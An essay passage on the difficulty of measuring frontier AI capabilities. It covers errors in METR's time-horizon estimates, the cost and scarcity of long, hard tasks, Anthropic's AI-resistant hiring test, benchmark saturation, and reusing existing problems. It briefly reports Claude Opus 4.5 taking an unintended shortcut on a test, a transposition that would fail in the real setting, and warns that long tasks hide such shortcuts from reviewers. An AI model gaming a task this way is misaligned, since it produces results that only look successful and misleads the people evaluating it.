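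The contributor also worries that using both methods could overstate how much a model has improved when it moves from easier tasks to harder ones. Baselines tend to cover the easier tasks and make them look a little too short, whereas estimates cover the harder ones and may make them look too long because testers have a reason to exaggerate.

### What the errors do to the trend

METR fits this equation to each model's results:

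P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

If every human time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the time it takes horizons to double stays the same. The doubling time changes only if that factor grows or shrinks with task length. If the true time is proportional to t^γ, where t is METR's rating, the true doubling time is METR's figure divided by γ.

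METR's tasks span a range of about 10,000 to 1 in length. If the shortest tasks are rated correctly, the longest are rated at half their true length, and the error grows steadily in between, then γ is about 1.08 and a doubling time of seven months, METR's figure for 2019 to 2025, would really be 6.5 months. The same twofold error has a larger effect over a tenfold range, where γ is 1.3 and a doubling time of four months becomes about three. METR's January note includes a similar warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in the estimates could mislead METR about how much progress sped up in 2025.

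The contributor tested how much the estimates mattered by removing the tasks with estimated lengths and repeating METR's analysis. The forecast barely changed, and on the overall trend AI systems would still be able to complete month-long tasks before 2030. The contributor suggests that METR may have adjusted the estimates well, or that most of the estimated tasks were so hard that no model had solved them, so their exact length hardly mattered. If the second explanation is right, errors in the estimates will matter more as models start to solve these tasks.

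In a second, more disputed test, the contributor kept only the HCAST tasks that METR had labelled fully private, and the forecast at first moved to mid-2039. One of the paper's authors replied that this left only 32 of 170 tasks, which widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or about 2.3. The selection had also removed all the very short tasks, so models from before 2023 failed everything and dropped out, leaving two years of progress to fit instead of six. The author said this widened the error bars by another factor of three, for a total factor of 6.9.

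Another METR researcher pointed out that the short SWAA tasks were private too, because METR had written them for the paper and never published them. The contributor put them back, along with three early models that had made the analysis crash, and changed the target from a calendar month (730 hours) to the month of work that METR meant (167 hours). The corrected forecast was mid-2030, or mid-2029 using only models since GPT-4o.

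METR was right about the statistics, as the contributor acknowledged in the post. But METR's reply also supports part of the original complaint. The person replying for METR wished it had 170 high-quality private tasks, each with a baseline, but said there had not been enough time to make that many. Claude wrote many of the short tasks that the analysis needed, so the trend depends partly on synthetic tasks.

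In November 2026, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) gave a more thorough check that treated each human time as uncertain. It accounted for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts and tasks whose human time was only estimated, and carried this uncertainty through to the models' horizons. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

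The horizons were less stable. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, so a ten-hour horizon would become roughly 13 to 15 hours. This supports the contributor's suspicion that the ratings are too short, although part of the increase may come from people who quit for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Uncertainty about the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If METR's baseliners as a group differed in speed from typical professionals as much as individual baseliners differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

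METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, a bias that might change the doubling time and that ErnestScribbler could not test for. This is plausible because Rein says METR matched people to tasks by hand according to their expertise. Strong baseliners would make the hard tasks look shorter than they are for an average professional, and models would then be improving faster than METR's figures suggest. METR could check this by having the same people attempt both easy and hard tasks, or by releasing enough data to compare individual baseliners, as the analysis asks.

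### Times for the newest tasks

METR enlarged its task collection by 34% in January 2026 (METR, 2026). The enlarged collection has about 230 tasks in 80 families of similar tasks, some with measured human times and others with estimates, according to a March note (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, also in March, that the long tasks were more likely to have guessed times. Cotra gives this as one reason for the wide intervals around the strongest models' horizons.

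Newsroom America reports that METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection. Kinniment and colleagues discuss difficulty estimation and baselining together in an appendix.

Estimates are probably unavoidable for tasks this long. By the cost formula, three successful baselines of a 160-hour task would cost $96,000, and few professionals can leave their jobs for a month to make one attempt. METR could still improve its estimates by asking the same estimators to estimate tasks that baseliners have already timed, without showing them the results, and correcting for any consistent error. But the correction would be based mostly on tasks of eight hours or less, and people who estimate those accurately may still be badly wrong about tasks that take a month.

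## Why long and complex tasks are hard to produce

Month-long tasks are hard to make as well as expensive to time. Problems that the leading models can't solve are getting scarce, and reviewers can't check very long work thoroughly. Each run of a finished task also costs more, and models may become able to solve it before the evaluator has used it much. These four limits need different remedies. More money pays for more runs, for example, but it doesn't help authors think of harder problems.

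### Size is not difficulty

A task can get much bigger without getting harder for an agent. Suppose the invoicing task's writer wants to make it too hard for a stronger model and raises the number of clients from 10 to 10,000. A person working by hand would need months, but an agent writes the same loop and waits a little longer. If the writer instead asks for 40 extra fields on each invoice, each in its own prescribed format, more agents will fail, but mostly through slips. A better version might keep the 10 clients but add that the year's invoices no longer match the bank statements, and ask the agent to find which of several earlier repairs caused this.

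Bercovich calls this last kind of difficulty conceptual. The agent has to find an approach, think before it acts and recover when something goes wrong. The 40 extra fields add only clerical difficulty. He agrees that models should get formats right, but considers this a different ability from the one Terminal-Bench is meant to test. His ideal task can be described in two paragraphs and may have a short solution. He is more interested in an agent that struggles with a problem for half an hour than in one that spends the time waiting for a program to compile.

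The distinction between clerical and conceptual difficulty is less clear in some occupations. A bank may reject a payment file because of one misplaced field, so a test of payroll work should require that precision. Evaluators still need to know which kind of difficulty a score reflects, because a simple format checker could remove many clerical failures but no conceptual ones.

The third edition of Terminal-Bench generally rejects any task that an average undergraduate could solve within a few days. This excludes simple compilers and operating systems. These are long programs, but they are also common course projects, so a model has probably seen many examples. A few days of a student's time can easily mean 20 hours of work, so a task can be long by METR's measure and still be too easy for Terminal-Bench.

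The rule is based on what people find hard, which Bercovich considers only a starting point. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but an interactive program may stop it completely. GPT-5 sometimes opened files in nano, a simple text editor, and got stuck because it couldn't operate it. Bercovich therefore recommends trial runs with models as the best available check on an author's guess about difficulty.

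### Running out of unsolved problems

By April 2026, many tasks that Bercovich had reviewed for Terminal-Bench 2 would have been too easy. A hiring test at Anthropic had a similar problem. Since early 2024, the company has given a take-home test to applicants for performance engineering jobs, which involve making programs run faster on specialised AI chips. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, published in January 2026, Hume described how he wrote the test and then had to redesign it as new Claude models caught up. Applicants could use AI, as they would in the job, so the test stopped working once their best strategy was to leave everything to Claude.

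Hume spent two weeks designing the original test. Applicants got a simulated chip and a slow program that searched tree-like structures, and had four hours to reduce the number of clock cycles the program needed. After fixing a bug, they could spread the work over several processor cores and try other kinds of parallel computing. The problem resembled the job but required no narrow expertise. About 1,000 people completed the test over a year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team.

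By May 2025, more than half of applicants would have done better by delegating the test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started version 2 of the test there. He tidied the starting code, added features to the simulated chip and removed the multi-core part, which Claude had already solved. He also cut the time limit to two hours, because finding a four-hour slot often delayed applicants by weeks. The new version depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code.

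Version 2 worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour and matched the best human result within two hours. Some colleagues wanted to ban AI, but Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted applicants to work as they would in the job. Others suggested requiring applicants to do much better than Claude did alone, but Hume feared that applicants would spend the first hour understanding the problem and the second trying to understand what Claude had done in the meantime.

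Hume next adapted one of the harder problems from his own work, which involved rearranging data on a chip without causing conflicts in its memory. Claude built the new test in less than a day. Opus 4.5 then avoided the rearrangement by transposing the whole computation, which Hume hadn't thought of. Transposing wouldn't have worked in the real case, so he changed the test to prevent it. With more time to think, the model solved the intended problem too. He concluded that Claude had plenty of examples to draw on, because engineers had struggled with the same problem on many platforms.

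Hume's replacement is a set of puzzles inspired by Zachtronics games, in which players write programs with a small set of unusual instructions. Applicants try to use as few instructions as possible and decide for themselves whether to build debugging tools. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried, and his colleagues could still outperform it. Early scores correlate well with the quality of applicants' previous work. But the puzzles look much less like the job, and Hume regrets that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". Anthropic's performance engineers now spend a lot of time debugging difficult problems, designing systems and simplifying Claude's code. He finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

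Claude could write the code for a new test quickly, but Hume needed two attempts to find a problem that Claude couldn't solve. Cheap AI labour therefore does little to relieve the shortage of such problems, especially since METR found no AI-designed evaluation useful. The shortage affects even experienced authors like Hume, who had done the job himself, knew the models well and could test his ideas on them before their release.

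A hiring test is an unusually hard case because a good applicant has to finish it in two hours. With unlimited time, the best human solution to the original problem was still well ahead of Claude's in January 2026. Benchmark authors can use that extra time by writing longer tasks. They may also find more ideas once they see what the organisers want. According to Bercovich, the Terminal-Bench 3 organisers rejected the first several proposals, but many good ones followed the first success.

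### Work that reviewers can't check

Reviewers spent three hours on the average Terminal-Bench 2.0 task. That is enough time to repeat a two-hour task from start to finish, but it is less than 8% of the time needed for a 40-hour task. For a task that long, the reviewer has to rely on the author's account, the tests and a few samples of the solution.

Bercovich sees this problem in evaluations where large groups of agents reproduce complex software. Outsiders have to trust the person who reviewed the work, such as Nicholas Carlini in Anthropic's experiment in building a C compiler with Claude. Bercovich recommends that authors without a reputation like his keep their tasks small enough for others to understand. Even if one expert's judgment is sound, a benchmark of 100 such projects would need 100 of these reviews, and a second team could hardly repeat them.

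A numerical result makes checking much easier. Some of Hume's applicants wrote small compilers, and he could score them without having foreseen that approach because the simulator counts clock cycles. But he could not tell from the count that Claude's transposed computation would have been useless in the original situation. He recognised this because he had done the real job. In a task that takes weeks, an agent has far more opportunities to find such a shortcut, and the author is less likely to know about each one.

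### What each run costs

An evaluator pays once to write a task but pays again to run it on every new model. Suppose 10 models attempt each of 100 tasks five times, which is 5,000 runs. The evaluation costs $10,000 at $2 a run and $500,000 at $100 a run. Using fewer tasks or attempts saves money but makes the scores noisier. Bercovich adds that expensive benchmarks get fewer entries because many developers can't afford to take part.

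Shorter time limits also save money, but they change the result. On a version of Hume's test, Claude Opus 4.5 got the program down to 1,579 clock cycles in two hours and 1,487 in 11.5 hours. Better supporting software later reduced this to 1,363. An evaluator who stops every attempt after two hours will miss these gains. Bercovich suspects that time limits hide a lot of useful information, and would like graders to record how solution quality changes over time. Terminal-Bench's developers tried telling agents how many minutes remained, but the agents behaved irrationally towards the end.

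Every change to the tasks creates more work, because older models have to be run again to keep their scores comparable. When METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, it recalculated the time horizons of only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software that let them use tools, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may delay its measurements of new models or force it to skip them.

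### When every task is too short

Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). In January, METR expanded the task set, raising the number of tasks that took at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This was still too few to measure the strongest models precisely. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that models would need almost 15 months to cross if time horizons double every four months.

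A simplified example shows why the interval gets so wide. Suppose a model passes 24 of 31 tasks, all rated at ten hours. Its success rate is 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 92%. To find its time horizon, METR has to extend the curve to the length at which the success rate would fall to 50%. For tasks of length t and a success rate p, the horizon is

h = t × 2^(L/b), where L = ln(p/(1 − p))

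and b is the amount by which L falls each time the task length doubles. If b is 0.6, the horizon is about 41 hours, with an interval from 18 to 170. For a model that passes half of the same tasks, the interval is only about 4 to 23 hours. The upper end moves furthest because a few extra successes make a large difference to L when the success rate is already high. If the model passes all 31 tasks, this calculation gives no upper limit at all. METR also has to estimate the slope b, which adds more uncertainty.

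In June 2026, a shortage of hard tasks limited a safety assessment. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities with these tasks and said it would need more hard, production-ready ones. An organisation may have plenty of ideas for tasks and still lack finished ones that it can trust.

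METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research and development projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR also considered the general trend and some information from Anthropic. This evidence is relevant, but it can't replace an upper bound, and part of it came from the model's developer.

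Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might soon be obsolete, but the longer task collection of November 2026 has kept it in use. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR can therefore place the strongest models on its scale again, although the scale relies on estimated human times for the longest tasks. Fithian recommends checking diagnostic plots alongside the time horizons to see whether human time is still a good guide to difficulty for AI, particularly when a collection grows to include longer tasks.

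The longer tasks can't show how far the progress extends to work that is hard to grade. Newsroom America explains that developers can use reinforcement learning in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. So the tasks that are easiest to grade are also the easiest to train on. METR added some tasks that require judgment, including one in which models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these additions but said that a fuller understanding would need much more work. Kinniment and colleagues write in their title that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

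### Tasks that expire

METR released its enlarged collection on 29 January 2026. Its progress report for December to February already described the collection as nearly saturated.

The best score on APEX-Agents, the benchmark of assignments in banking, law and consulting, also rose quickly, from about 30% in February 2026 to about 75% by autumn. These figures are comparable only if the tasks, rubrics and grading method stayed the same. Even then, some of the gain may come from training on the tasks, because the benchmark's creators published all 480 with their answers. The benchmark is still useful at 75%, where the standard error is about two percentage points and a six-point difference between two models is fairly clear. If scores kept rising at the same rate, the best score would reach 100% in another four or five months. Progress may slow before then, since the remaining tasks are likely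 to include the hardest ones and those with faulty rubrics.

The files alone are expensive. Suppose four experts, each paid $90 an hour, spent seven eight-hour days on each of the benchmark's 33 simulated projects. Each project would cost about $20,000, and all 33 about $670,000, before anybody wrote a task. If the benchmark can separate leading models for nine months, the files cost roughly $74,000 per month of use, twice as much as if it lasted 18 months.

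Authors also have to write tasks for models more capable than the current ones. Suppose the current time horizon is 40 hours, it doubles every 3.6 months, and a new collection takes nine months to build. The horizon will be about 226 hours by then. If the tasks are to remain useful for another nine months, some of them must take people around 1,280 hours, or 32 full working weeks. Three successful attempts at one such task would cost $768,000 under the baseline cost formula.

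### The Benchmark Ceiling

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that benchmarks lose their value in a predictable way and become more expensive to replace. They write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, for example from contamination, and ε is random error. B is the benchmark's validity, so a lower B makes the random error larger. They calculate it by adding up the contribution of every task j:

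B = Σ ωⱼ φ(θⱼ − c)(1 − zⱼ).

Here ωⱼ is the weight of the task, θⱼ its difficulty, c the capability of the leading models, and zⱼ the task's exposure to contamination or to developers who optimise for the benchmark. The function φ is highest when a task's difficulty matches the models' capability. A task contributes little if every model passes it or every model fails it.

With five uncontaminated tasks of difficulty 1 to 5, each with a weight of 1, and φ(x) = e^(−x²), B is about 1.77 when capability is 3, and the middle task contributes the most. When capability reaches 6, B falls to about 0.39, and the random error in the scores is 4.6 times as large. The hardest task now supplies 95% of B because the models' capability exceeds its difficulty by the least.

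To restore the benchmark, its owner needs new tasks with difficulty close to c. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a task, C(θ), is convex, so each additional step in difficulty costs more than the last. They argue that writing a very hard task takes expertise in a field, judgment that is hard to put into rules, familiarity with the ways AI fails, and skill in designing tests. Few people have all four, and hiring thousands of less expert authors would mostly produce easy or medium tasks. This argument is plausible and fits Hume's experience, but the model does not derive the convex cost from anything more basic.

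Whether costs are convex also depends on how difficulty is measured. At $100 an hour, with half of all attempts succeeding, three successful baselines cost $600 for each hour of a task's length. The cost is linear if difficulty is measured in hours but convex if it is measured in doublings of length, since going from 10 to 20 hours adds $6,000 and going from 20 to 40 hours adds $12,000. Models' time horizons have been doubling at fairly regular intervals, so evaluators could face steeply rising costs even if there were plenty of experts.

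The model also leaves out faulty tasks, which tend to accumulate in a search for hard questions, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Esposito and Zhang themselves list disputed answers among the features of hard questions. Evaluators who want the hardest tasks are therefore paying partly for experts' time to settle what the right answer is.

The evidence about cost comes from micro1, a company that sells expert labour to AI developers, and covers more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour on micro1's tasks than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% for the most difficult tasks and scarcest credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium was 28 percentage points higher for workers on the most difficult quarter of tasks than for those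 on the easiest quarter.

These figures support the claim that harder work costs more. They are weak evidence that the cost rises at an increasing rate, because showing that requires comparing several successive steps, and the gap between the top and bottom quarters is only one step. The data also cover AI training and evaluation work in general, so they don't show what it costs to write a task that a leading model fails. And micro1 benefits commercially if customers believe expert judgment is scarce, which is a good reason to look for the same pattern in another company's data.

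Esposito and Zhang also argue that benchmark builders have too little incentive to spend, because they receive only a share, α, of a benchmark's value to everyone who uses the scores. Suppose a year of reliable scores is worth $2 million to all users together, but α is 0.2. The builder has no reason to spend more than $400,000, even if spending $1 million would be well worth it for the users as a whole. Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding and independent institutions that keep current tasks secret but publish how they choose authors, check for contamination and retire old tasks. Secrecy would keep the tasks useful for longer, but models would still learn to solve them as the models improved.

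### Using problems that already exist

Evaluators can avoid some of the work of inventing large tasks by starting from existing programs, open research questions or people's daily work.

In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, models rebuild existing programs from a precise specification. Somebody has already done the hard work of designing a large, coherent program, and the original shows that the task is possible. An evaluator can give both versions the same inputs and compare their outputs, without asking an expert to read thousands of lines of code. Reusing existing programs therefore makes it much easier to produce long tasks that can be graded automatically.

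But a precise specification removes many of the decisions that make a real software project difficult. The agent doesn't have to find out what users want, choose which features to leave out or notice that the request is a mistake. A large program may also consist of many routine features, which would make the task long but not conceptually hard. If the original code is public, a model may have trained on it. Matching outputs also can't show whether a programmer could maintain the new code.

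FrontierMath: Open Problems, also from Epoch AI, uses unsolved mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. This is possible when finding an answer is much harder than confirming it. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large numbers, but recovering them from their product may be very difficult. No model can have memorised a solution that nobody has found, and the reviewer doesn't have to be better at mathematics than the model.

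Unsolved problems have no oracle solution, so the evaluator needs to test the checker especially carefully on easier cases. There is no human baseline either, and a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for 20 years can't be meaningfully placed on a scale of working hours. If every model fails a problem, the result doesn't show which model is better. Once a model succeeds and the solution becomes public, later models may have been trained on it. Requiring a checkable answer also favours problems that ask for a specific number or object over those that call for a new theory.

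The third source is work that people are already doing. Bercovich finds it "kind of crazy" that major AI developers commission semi-artificial tasks when people solve real problems every day. He suggests that anyone who has just spent a few hours on a problem has the beginnings of a task. He expects difficult tasks to come from people in fields such as finance who aren't programmers but build software by instructing AI. They have problems that a professional task author might never think of.

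Problems taken from people's daily work still need clear instructions, a safe copy of the files and a fair verifier, and the person who solved the problem may have no interest in supplying them. Much of the material will be confidential. If the person used an AI model, its developer may also have a record of the whole conversation. Most daily work is routine, so evaluators have to search through a lot of it to find the hardest problems, and a representative sample will include many tasks that models can already do.

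Researchers can also study the work as it happens, without turning it into tasks. METR did this with a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. In a follow-up study, according to METR, some developers declined to take part or left out particular jobs because they expected AI to speed that work up, so the raw results probably understated the benefit. Many developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each job took. METR is now looking at other methods, including automated analysis of the records coding agents leave.

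Epoch AI's test on its own work, which Hong reported, avoids some of these problems because every model gets the same jobs. But someone must save each job in its original state, write down the request and grade every result. An organisation that wants to repeat the test regularly therefore needs staff whose job includes making tasks.
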